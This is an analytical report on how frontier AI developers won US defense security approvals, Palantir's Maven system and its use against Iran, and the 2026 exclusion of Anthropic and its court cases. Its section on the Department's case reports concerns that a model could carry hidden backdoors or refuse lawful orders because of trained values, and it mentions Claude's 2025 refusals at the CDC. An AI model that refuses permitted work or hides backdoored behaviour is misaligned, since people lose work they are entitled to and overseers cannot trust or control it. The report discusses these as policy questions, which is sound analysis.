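The Department has good reason to restrict access to its prompts, because an adversary could learn what the United States was worried about from military planners' questions, and each additional person who can read them adds to the risk of a leak. Developers also want some access, since they cannot repair faults or enforce contract terms if they know nothing about how customers use the model. Cleared staff let the two sides compromise, and give a developer knowledge that an equally capable rival would find hard to get.

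### How the four developers got their approvals

Anthropic's path through the levels was irregular. Defense and intelligence agencies were using Claude in 2024, and Poulson dates the company's work with the CIA to late 2023 at the latest. Claude Gov reached the Department through partners' platforms in March 2025, but Claude did not receive approval at FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5 until June 2025. DCSA granted the company's Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

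Military users were therefore working with Claude before it had those June approvals, because a developer can reach them through a partner's approved system. According to the court, Anthropic's own clearance enabled it to support classified national-security projects. The approvals may also have helped with civilian sales, since in August 2025 Anthropic and GSA announced an agreement to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

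When DCSA cleared Anthropic, the company's terms already prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court took this as evidence that the Department had not then seen those limits as a security risk. But a clearance reflects what officials know when they grant it, and the government argued that Anthropic's later behavior had destroyed its trust in the company.

OpenAI's approvals came in an even less orderly sequence. It reached an agreement for classified work in February 2026. Two months later, ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's API for developers received FedRAMP's Moderate rating (OpenAI, 2026). By the end of August, versions of ChatGPT and Grok had cleared Impact Level 5, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

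Google was quicker at Level 5. When Gemini joined GenAI.mil in December 2025, officials said the other developers' models would soon follow, but ChatGPT and Grok took almost nine more months. Google owned a cloud with its own Level 5 authorization, which Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* describes. That could have saved it time, although differences in negotiations or technical work may also explain the gap.

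xAI had less history with the government, but its merger with SpaceX may have given it access to experienced security staff. The merger could not have replaced the approval of Grok itself, because DISA authorizes a particular service and not its owner. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, describe a plan to use Grok on both classified and unclassified networks.

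Google and xAI also have agreements for classified work, but those agreements do not show when, or at what level, officials approved the finished systems. The startup Reflection won an agreement for classified networks before it had publicly released a model, which shows that the Department can choose a supplier well before there is a system to run.

### A worked example of an 18-month wait

Suppose Developer A has a Top Secret facility clearance and Developer B does not. On January 1, 2027, B releases a model that matches A's on every standard test, and it finds a sponsor the same day. If B's vetting takes 18 months, as Anthropic's did, B would receive its clearance on July 1, 2028.

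Gaps between models are much shorter than B's wait. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American one was about six months behind. B's wait would be six times the first gap and three times the second, even though B's model was not behind in quality.

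The Department's targets make the wait a greater disadvantage. A January 2026 strategy memo calls for suppliers to make new models available to the military within 30 days of public release, and treats this as a primary criterion for future purchases, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Developer A could try to meet that target with every new model, while Developer B might release several models during its 18-month wait without being able to offer any of them directly for Top Secret work.

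Meanwhile, A could complete a prototype and move on to a production contract. Even if B eventually had the better model, the Department might already have chosen a supplier.

The example exaggerates the barrier in some ways. Eighteen months is one company's experience, and nobody has published an average to compare it with. B could sell to unclassified users in the meantime, or reach classified users through a partner. It could also have started the clearance process while its model was still in training, so that both were ready at the same time. But B would then have needed a sponsor willing to state that the company required classified information when it did not yet have a competitive model to offer.

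### How far the government can shorten the wait

The government has made the most progress on accreditation for civilian use. In August 2025 FedRAMP began giving priority to conversational AI services that federal employees would use routinely. To qualify, a service needed demand from at least five major agencies or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers. It also had to be able to meet the security requirements within two months, according to FedRAMP (2025). These conditions helped developers that agencies already knew.

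ChatGPT Enterprise was first on the priority list, and OpenAI planned to complete its authorization at the Low level by early November. At the end of December, GSA still expected to finish its first three AI authorizations at that level in January, according to GSA's *AI in action* (2025). Although this was later than OpenAI had planned, the priority route was still fast by federal standards.

A broader version of this route, called FedRAMP 20x, no longer requires a sponsoring agency. It relies more on measurable evidence of security and less on long written descriptions. FedRAMP opened it to applicants for Classes B and C on August 31, 2026 (FedRAMP, *Propelling Change*, 2026). About two months later, the AI search company Perplexity earned the first full Class C certification (Will, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, 2026). ChatGPT had a Class C certification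 from the earlier pilot, Gemini for Government had a pilot certification in Class B, and Anthropic had begun the process for some products. Perplexity is much smaller than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so the new route seems to help firms that lack a large government business.

As of November 2026, no service had a Class D certification through 20x, the faster route. Class D is the successor to High, and it matters most for sensitive military work because DISA's January 2025 guide uses the High standard as the starting point for Impact Levels 5 and 6. FedRAMP will stop accepting new applications under its older process on June 11, 2027. A newcomer that wants Level 5 approval may therefore have to apply under the older process before then, wait for Class D to open, or persuade a military organization to pay for a full assessment.

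Officials are also trying to speed up facility clearances. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced a plan to sponsor startups so they can join classified discussions before winning a major contract. That would make finding a sponsor much easier. DIU would hold each clearance for more than a year, according to *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* (Vincent, 2026).

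Blake Moore, DCSA's chief operating officer, said at the same event that the agency was clearing such companies five to six times faster. The agency now works on facilities, staff and infrastructure in parallel and uses AI to sort cases. If Anthropic's 18-month wait shrank by that factor, it would take 3 to 3.6 months, which is roughly how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

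That calculation is probably too optimistic for a frontier developer. Moore gave no starting figure, and the faster process is for startups backed by venture capital. A company with thousands of employees and many large investors may take longer to examine. Its engineers would also need their own clearances, and a Top Secret clearance took about seven months in late 2025. DCSA says AI has cut background checks "from months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). But the official quoted in that article described software that makes very small decisions and passes them to a person, which is only part of deciding whether to grant a clearance.

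Senior officials want the approvals to move faster. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created a "barrier removal SWAT team" with power to waive some requirements, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave defense and intelligence leaders 120 days to revise their purchasing to bring in several AI suppliers quickly, according to Small Wars Journal's summary. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with its policy. New suppliers may therefore enter more easily but also face a greater risk of losing their contracts.

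Prescott Paulin, a Pentagon official who works with industry, defended the faster process by saying that adversaries are "not going to pause the bombing while we get compliant". Delay does hurt the military, since soldiers may be using a worse tool while a better one waits for paperwork. But haste is also risky, because officials created these checks to keep foreign governments and careless companies away from military secrets, and a mistake that exposes those secrets may be impossible to undo.

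Faster approvals would also weaken the advantage of companies that already have approval. The government largely controls how long companies wait and which ones it sponsors first. Sarah Pearson, who leads the DIU program, said the program would apply the same criteria to every applicant and DCSA would keep the final decision. Those rules would limit favoritism, but DIU would still choose which technology fields to open.

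### Former officials and reserve officers

Companies can gain some familiarity with classified work by recruiting people who have done it. OpenAI's best-known example is Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led both the National Security Agency (NSA) and U.S. Cyber Command. He joined the company's board in June 2024, and OpenAI said he would serve on the board's safety and security committee.

Poulson asked OpenAI whether it had done anything to reduce a real or apparent conflict of interest over its October 2025 training contract with Cyber Command, and the company did not respond. The concern is that a former commander's relationships could get a company a meeting or a sale that an equally good competitor would not get.

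Poulson's reporting does not show that Nakasone played any part in the award. He had left the command about 20 months before the contract began. A company whose models are valuable to foreign spies also has an ordinary reason to want such a director, since it needs people who understand how those spies operate. Still, OpenAI could easily have said whether Nakasone had stayed out of the deal.

Poulson also notes that the contract was active in March 2026, when OpenAI announced that the Department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services under its new classified agreement. The contract did not contradict that statement, because Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency. But Nakasone had led both Cyber Command and the NSA, and readers of the announcement could easily have assumed that OpenAI had weaker ties to the NSA and organizations close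 to it than it did.

In June 2025, the Army commissioned four technology executives: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, an adviser to Thinking Machines Lab who had earlier led research at OpenAI. The obvious objection is that they could advise the Army to buy what their companies sell. The Army has promised to keep them out of its dealings with contractors, and it can fairly argue that few of its officers have built frontier models.

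The Army's assurance covers purchases better than it covers what executives learn. An executive who never sees a bid can still learn which problems the Army finds hardest and take that knowledge back to work. OpenAI may gain little more from this, since its 2025 agreement already provides for briefings on military plans. Meta and Thinking Machines Lab had no such agreement, so they could learn more from talking with Army planners.

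Anthropic took the more conventional step of forming an advisory council on national security and the public sector in August 2025. Its members included former senators Roy Blunt and Jon Tester and former acting secretary of defense Patrick Shanahan. Six months later, the President ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The advisers may have helped in ways outsiders cannot see, but their connections did not preserve Anthropic's access when it had an important disagreement with the administration.

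Developers would struggle to do classified work without hiring from government and its contractors. OpenAI's notice for a security manager requires applicants to have active Top Secret eligibility, access to compartmented intelligence and a current polygraph test when they apply. Few people from elsewhere could meet these conditions, because getting a clearance requires a sponsor. Restrictions on what former officials may do, such as a bar on discussing a sale with their old command, would therefore burden developers less than a ban on hiring them.

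## Palantir and cloud providers as the route to military users

A developer that lacks some of these approvals can still reach military users through companies that have them. Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks inside Palantir's software, which ran on Amazon's cloud. The arrangement saved Anthropic a long wait, but it put two other companies between Anthropic and the people using Claude.

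### The layers between a model and a soldier

Suppose an intelligence analyst on a Secret network wants to know which ships left a certain port this week. The analyst types the question into the integrator's software, which checks what the analyst is allowed to see, searches the connected databases for reports and images of the port, and puts the relevant passages into a prompt. A language model running on AI chips in a data center approved for Secret data writes an answer. The integrator's software then displays it, perhaps with the ships marked on a map.

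Different companies usually supply these layers. Toh and Ayoub describe a 2022 contract worth up to $9 billion under which Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle provide the Pentagon's cloud computing. A frontier developer supplies the model, and an integrator such as Palantir supplies the data connections, the permissions and the interface that analysts use.

The model is probably the easiest layer to replace. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic only provided the model to the Department or to a prime contractor. Claude stayed fixed once installed, so Anthropic could improve it only by replacing it with a newly trained model. The surrounding software therefore had to accept new models even if the Department never changed suppliers.

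Cloud providers and the Department tested each new version of the model before approving it. They gave it prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its answers with answers from other models and from people. Anthropic did not run or supervise the tests and only responded to the Department's feedback and requests.

Anthropic's contractual relationship with the Department was also indirect, since the partners that ran the platforms had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told the court that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation while commenting to a software vendor that supported the Department. Anthropic's chief executive later confirmed that the company had no objection to that use.

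### How Anthropic borrowed an approval

In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced that they were offering the Claude 3 and 3.5 models to US intelligence and defense agencies. Users reached Claude through Palantir's AI Platform (AIP), which connects language models to a customer's own data. AWS supplied the underlying cloud and SageMaker, a service for running AI models. Claude ran in an environment for which Palantir already had Impact Level 6 accreditation, which covers data classified up to Secret. Palantir suggested using Claude to find patterns in large amounts of data, review documents and help officials make urgent decisions.

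Anthropic could thus reach Secret-level users seven months before Claude was approved for sensitive unclassified work and eight months before the company's first direct agreement with the CDAO. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) noted that companies already familiar with government contracting "have a leg-up". Amazon could gain both as the host and as a major investor in Anthropic.

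Anthropic took a similar route to unclassified users in April 2025 by joining FedStart, a Palantir service that hosts other companies' products on approved infrastructure. FedScoop's *Palantir, Anthropic, Google deepen ties on government AI use with Claude partnership* explains that an AI company can win its own FedRAMP authorization or use a provider that already has one. Anthropic was interested in getting its own but relied on FedStart in the meantime.

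A company using FedStart packages its application in containers, which bundle software with everything it needs to run. Palantir runs the containers inside its accredited environment and handles encryption, security scanning, changes to the system and responses to break-ins. In a brochure for the service, Palantir (2023) lists the costs a company would otherwise face, including consultants, outside auditors, cloud licenses and engineers to set up and maintain the system.

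Palantir said FedStart would make the Claude application available at FedRAMP High and Impact Level 5 on Google Cloud servers. Anthropic expected to start offering it to millions of federal employees within months. Anthropic did not need to build a government cloud to do this, but it now relied on Google, which sold competing models, and on Palantir, which controlled the accredited environment.

A developer that reaches military users through a partner's approval does not hold that approval itself, and it can lose access even if its model still passes every security test. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) reports that when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, the company had to stop working with Palantir on military systems.

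### What the Maven Smart System does

The best-known product of this arrangement was the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, the drone-footage program that Google left after protests in 2018. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes the system from the wider Maven program, which also develops software that recognizes targets in images. The Maven Smart System combines that software's results on a digital map with data from sources such as intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images, radar and cell phone locations. Commanders use the system to follow a battle and choose possible targets.

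A language model lets Maven's users ask for this information in ordinary words. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory, summarizing an April 2026 Euractiv article, says Claude provides Maven's natural-language interface. International Business Times Australia's *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War* reports that models such as Claude also helped with analysis and simulating possible scenarios.

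Another use is reading. Officials say Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day, as Terrill reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026). Reading that much would take 20,000 analysts at 300 pages a day each.

Palantir won its main Maven contract by a route that is now open to the four developers with CDAO awards. It completed a prototype under an other transaction agreement and then received a production contract without competition, according to HigherGov's *W911QX24D0012*. The contract was worth $480 million over five years when it began in May 2024, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. HigherGov lists about $293 million, or 23% of that ceiling, as used. By comparison, the Pentagon had committed about $8 million to the four developers combined when they signed their 2025 agreements.

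Maven's funding is also becoming more secure. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Department to make the system a program of record, a long-term program with its own line in the budget. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) reports that Feinberg also moved the system's management to the CDAO. The office that made the awards to the developers would therefore also run the system in which military users would use some of their models.

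The Pentagon requested more than $1.5 billion for fiscal 2027 to give more people access to Maven, according to DefenseScoop (2026). That is more than the ceiling of the entire existing contract, which runs through 2029. Congress decides the budget, so the Pentagon may not get the full amount.

Maven had more than 20,000 active users in May 2025, over twice as many as in January, according to Vincent (2025). Palantir says the number has doubled every six months for more than two years, and CSIS used that rate to estimate a later total of roughly 80,000. That estimate is far below the 1.3 million employees who have used the Department's general AI tools, but Maven's users include the staff who plan operations in every combatant command.

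### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States began its air and missile campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on February 28, 2026. It struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran*. Officials told reporters they had used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. After three weeks, the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS estimate cited by Al-Monitor (2026).

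The Decoder relays a Washington Post report that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said Maven also helped choose the weapons. These reports are fairly good evidence that the military used Maven heavily, but weaker evidence about Claude's role, because Maven also contains image-recognition software and ordinary databases. A target could have appeared on the list because of a satellite image that Claude never processed.

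The target counts also measure speed and give little information about accuracy. On the first day of the campaign, a bombing destroyed a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly students. Klare cites a New York Times report that an ongoing US investigation had found the United States responsible. That finding alone does not show whether Maven or any language model contributed to the mistake. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war.

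Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, argues that a system that cuts the time between finding a target and striking it from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. Toh and Ayoub worry that officers who are supposed to check a computer's suggestions may become too willing to accept them. Both the advantage and the danger come from speed, and both depend at least as much on how Palantir and the military design the system as on which language model it uses.

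### Could Palantir replace the developer more easily than the Pentagon could replace Palantir?

Palantir is smaller than the leading developers but has a larger military business. Its total revenue was $2.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 96% from a year earlier (Gerut, *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*, 2026). That was about a seventh of Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter. But Palantir's Army agreement has a ceiling of $10 billion, 50 times that of any CDAO award to a developer.

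Palantir can also sell the same system to allies. NATO has bought a version of Maven, and Poland signed a five-year contract worth $300 million, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Ministry of Defense happy with purchase of AI from Palantir* (2026).

A supplier's bargaining power depends on what the customer would lose by switching to the next best option. As an invented example that leaves out the cost of the switch itself, suppose Maven is worth $100 million a year to the Department with its current model and $95 million with a competitor's. The developer can then charge at most $5 million more than its competitor before the Department would do better to switch. If replacing Palantir would reduce Maven's value to $60 million while another company rebuilt the data connections, Palantir could charge up to $40 million more than that company. At benchmark parity, when the competing model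 is just as good, the developer can charge nothing extra, while Palantir's advantage stays the same.

Maven's growing role in daily work makes Palantir harder to replace. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). The military now also uses it for logistics, readiness and budget data. Once the older systems are gone, the military would have to replace several tools at once to leave Palantir.

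Users are also getting used to working in Maven. About 5,500 Marines used it in the month before an August 2026 training event, and the Marine Corps now files its situation reports through a Maven application. Since October, a new license has let every Marine command use the system. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* (Stenson, 2026) describes how the Army is adding Maven to its training and education. An officer who learned to plan operations in Maven would have to learn a new system if Palantir left, but might notice only a change in the style of the answers if Palantir replaced the AI model.

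The importance of connections also came up in Vincent's interviews with GenAI.mil users. One official paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official said this was because GenAI.mil could not connect to an email inbox or run agents the user had built. The comparison is not clean because it involved different sets of models, but it suggests that a good model is much less useful without access to the user's data and tools.

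Some of what makes Palantir hard to replace belongs to the government. Terrill describes Maven as a government-owned platform that Palantir developed, and the government also owns the military's data. But Palantir, in documents that CSIS reviewed, describes the system as "powered by the Palantir Platform". The government could own Maven and still find it difficult to run without Palantir's software.

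The model may matter more than this suggests. The quality of Maven's language features depended on the model behind them, and Bloomberg Government reported that Claude Gov was a favorite among defense staff because it was easy to use. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, expected removing it to be "painful for all involved". Michael said users also noticed differences between Claude's successors. An integrator whose models were clearly worse than a competitor's might eventually lose its customers.

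It is hard to give Claude most of the credit, however, because Palantir won the $480 million Maven contract six months before it announced its partnership with Anthropic. If the number of users really had been doubling every six months for more than two years, that growth probably also began before Claude arrived. Growth was slightly faster in early 2025, when Claude was available, but the Pentagon was also expanding access then.

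Anthropic was strongest when the Pentagon had few alternatives to Claude. Bloomberg Government wrote in March 2026 that Claude had until recently been the only AI system able to run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. But Microsoft's Azure had won approval in 2025 to offer OpenAI's models at the highest classification level, so Claude may have been the only system in use rather than the only one approved. Either way, Anthropic's advantage came partly from its access to classified users, and it shrank when other models gained the same access.

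By September 2026, the Department had moved Maven from Claude to other models, including ChatGPT and Grok, but had kept Palantir. This is good evidence that Palantir's position was more secure than Anthropic's. It is weaker evidence of Palantir's power over developers, because Palantir made the change after the government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Palantir could not simply have kept Claude in Maven, even if it thought Claude was better.

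Palantir can reduce its dependence on any one developer by using several. On an earnings call in November 2026, Karp talked about matching each task to its "optimal model" and about fine-tuned open-weight models inside AIP, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CEO Karp bets on Sovereign AI* (2026). Open-weight models are especially useful to an integrator because their developers cannot withdraw them. But the best ones are several months behind the best closed models, so Palantir would probably get worse performance on the hardest tasks if it used only open-weight models.

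The Department has good reasons to standardize on one platform, even though this strengthens Palantir. Emelia Probasco, a senior fellow at the same Georgetown center as Kahn, told DefenseScoop that a common system lets commands share data and that formal program status prompts the services to provide training and maintenance. She also worried that the new structure could squash the innovation that had made Maven popular. A former senior defense official supported Feinberg's changes but said making Maven the main command platform "would lock them in for a decade".

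### Owning the cloud or renting access

Google can supply more of these layers itself than Anthropic or OpenAI can. It designs AI chips, runs a cloud approved for sensitive military data and trains Gemini. Owning the cloud may have helped Gemini reach GenAI.mil before its competitors.

A cloud owner can also benefit when customers choose a competitor's model. Kelly presented the FedStart arrangement as a way for agencies to use Claude in addition to Gemini on Google Cloud. Google presumably earns something from hosting whichever model they use. Anthropic earns money only if customers choose Claude, and must share some of it with its hosts. Amazon and Microsoft have a similar advantage because they can host several developers' models on their own classified clouds.

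A developer that rents cloud infrastructure can still reach military users sooner than one that owns it. Anthropic owned no government cloud, but Claude was in use on classified networks well before Google announced an agreement for classified work. Partners with the right approvals and existing military customers helped Anthropic more than owning a data center would have. Renting from several clouds also makes a developer somewhat less dependent on any single host. The FedStart version of Claude, for example, could run on both Amazon's and Google's model-hosting services.

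The government can exclude a developer whether or not it owns a cloud. An order to remove Gemini from military systems would hurt Google less than a similar order hurt Anthropic, since Google could keep selling cloud services to the same customers. But owning a cloud does not give Google the software that officers use to plan operations. To reach Maven's users, Gemini would need to be integrated into Palantir's software, as Claude did.

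## The 2026 exclusion of Anthropic and the state's power to withdraw access

At the start of 2026, Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance, a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million and a model in use on classified networks. By the first week of March, the President had ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The company sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and it won in one court and lost in the other.

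### How a contract clause led to a government-wide ban

The dispute began over an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the Department use a model for any purpose the law permits, without further limits set by the developer. The Department asked Anthropic to accept the clause in the fall of 2025. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, began discussing the terms on December 4. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring the clause in every Department contract for AI services.

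Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but still refused to let the Department use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gives an example of autonomous warfare in which Claude identifies a military target, decides that the conditions for an attack exist, and launches the weapon. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore more about who could rule out these uses than about any plan to use Claude for them.

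They also argued in public. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against some government uses of AI, and in February he gave the New York Times an interview on the subject. News coverage that winter quoted Hegseth as saying the Department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic executives. According to an account that the government does not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said that the Department had many other vendors and that none of them would ever hold a veto over it. He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses".

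Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Department, the Department's partners or any other agency. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government require companies to fill orders for national defense. He would then declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

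These threats are hard to reconcile if Hegseth feared that Anthropic would sabotage its model, because forcing an unwilling company to keep supplying the model would increase that danger. They make more sense as two ways to end Anthropic's control over how the military used Claude, either by removing the company or by taking away its right to refuse.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He wrote that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Department wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Department six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. Just over an hour later, Hegseth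 directed the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

The Department prepared its written justification afterward. On Monday, March 2, Michael completed a four-page memo on the risk, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. Anthropic received the official notice on March 4, but that morning Michael had also sent Amodei new contract language with the message "I think we are very close here". Later that week, the Department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

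### What the two supply chain laws require

Congress passed 10 U.S.C. § 3252 in 2010 because it feared that a globalized technology industry had exposed military systems to attack. The Department's 2012 instructions for applying it describe sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The other law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and agencies across the government can use it.

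| Question | 2010 law (§ 3252) | 2018 law (§ 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What might they do? | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What does the law protect? | National security systems | Covered information technology |
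| What must the official find? | Exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Who must receive notice? | Committees of Congress | The supplier, with a chance to respond before the decision unless the need is urgent |
| Which court hears a challenge? | A federal district court heard Anthropic's | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |
| What must contractors stop doing? | Supplying the company's products for national security systems | Using the company for work on the agency's contracts |

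Before excluding a supplier under the 2010 law, the Secretary must also consult procurement officials and tell Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. The Department's own regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

The 2010 law restricts court review when the government limits disclosure of its decision. Anthropic had several ways around this restriction, according to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law. The government eventually filed its entire record publicly, and a federal court in San Francisco decided the case.

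Neither law went as far as Hegseth's post. Suppose a company makes aircraft parts for the Air Force and uses Claude in a chatbot for its civilian customers. Under the post, it would have to stop using Claude entirely or give up its military business. The two laws would let it keep the chatbot but bar it from using Claude in its work on Air Force contracts. Government lawyers conceded that no statute authorized the wider ban, but Hegseth did not withdraw it.

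In a preliminary ruling that March, the Northern District of California (2026) said the government had never before given this designation to an American company.

### The Department's case

The Department's main argument is that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military operations, because voters can remove a President but not the head of an AI company. On this view, a contract that gives a developer the final say over a category of operations transfers part of a public decision to a private company, even if the company chooses well.

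As an example of this, Michael's declaration described a negotiating session on December 4 in which, he said, Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. If a commander needed an exception to defend a base against a swarm of drones, the drones could arrive before anyone answered the phone, even if Anthropic was willing to agree at once.

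Contract limits can also cause uncertainty when nobody asks for an exception. The D.C. Circuit cited the dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation as an example. Anthropic turned out to have no objection, but a commander who doesn't know that in advance has to plan for the possibility that the company will object.

The Department's other main argument is that the models themselves pose a risk. Michael's memo described Anthropic as a "hostile party" and warned of hidden biases and "backdoors", meaning concealed ways to change or control a system. Such flaws are hard to rule out because nobody can read a large language model's parameters and predict everything it will do, and testers cannot try every situation that a war will produce. A customer therefore has to trust the developer more than it would have to trust the maker of a truck, which its own mechanics can take apart.

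Anthropic's training methods give this argument some support. The company trains Claude to follow a written constitution of values and principles, and Amodei has described the result as a model with its own "identity, character, values, and personality". A model with such values might refuse a lawful order in circumstances that no tester had tried, and the Department would find out only when the refusal happened.

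The Department also addressed why it did not simply stop buying Claude. Even if it ended its own agreement with Anthropic, Claude might still reach military systems inside a subcontractor's software, a route that a supply chain designation closes.

Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief for the government, accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and refuse to do business with it. He objected to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses. This objection does not depend on Anthropic being wrong about autonomous weapons or surveillance. The Department could share Anthropic's concerns about both and still want its own officers to decide when they applied.

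### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's main reply is that it acted openly. It put its limits in a contract, the Department knew about them, and the two sides had worked under similar terms for two years. Unlike a saboteur, who hides what a product will do, Anthropic told its customer which uses it would not support. The Department was free to reject those terms and buy from someone else.

Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing the limits. It could not change a model already running on military systems, and because it could not see the Department's prompts, it might never know if the Department broke the contract.

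Anthropic offered several times to help move the Department to another supplier. This is important evidence that it was not trying to hold the military hostage, because a company doing that would want the transition to be slow and difficult. Anthropic also said it had never objected to a particular military operation or tried to limit the use of its technology case by case.

Anthropic had different reasons for the two limits. It believed Claude was not reliable enough to conduct autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people before anyone noticed. Its concerns about surveillance were partly legal. Amodei told Michael that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote the current rules. An "any lawful use" clause might therefore permit the surveillance that worried Anthropic.

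Anthropic also pointed out that the Department wanted to keep using Claude for up to six more months while forbidding other contractors to use it on military work. This would be an odd way to handle a dangerous model. The Department could reply that removing software from classified systems takes time and that stopping in the middle of a war would be dangerous too. That would explain the delay, but it makes the claim of an immediate threat harder to believe.

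Anthropic's account is weaker on what happens before it delivers a model. Its lack of remote access addresses the fear that it might shut Claude down during an operation, but not the fear that Claude might refuse a task because of how Anthropic had trained it. Claude's 2025 refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention are a mild example, though that agency was using the commercial model and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The Department's tests of each version could catch many refusals, and its lawyers offered no evidence in the San Francisco case that those tests were inadequate.

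### Why Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic

On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government could choose another AI supplier but had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response.

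Lin found the government's reason for punishing Anthropic in its own statements. In a February 27 post, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and the President called it a "radical left, woke company". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown as the company behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also noted that officials announced the punishment on social media before they had written the justification. She thought this made little sense unless they wanted to make a public example of Anthropic.

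The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause in silence. Lin rejected this partly because the government's lawyers had said they were concerned that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model whatever its contract allowed. Signing the contract would not have removed that risk, yet Hegseth had told the company on February 24 that it could avoid the designation by signing.

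Lin's evidence about timing is less conclusive. She stressed that the orders came the day after Amodei's public refusal, but Hegseth had set the deadline two days before that statement, so the missed deadline alone could explain the orders. Still, Amodei's essay and interview came before the meeting, and a missed deadline does not explain why the official memo treated press statements as a security risk.

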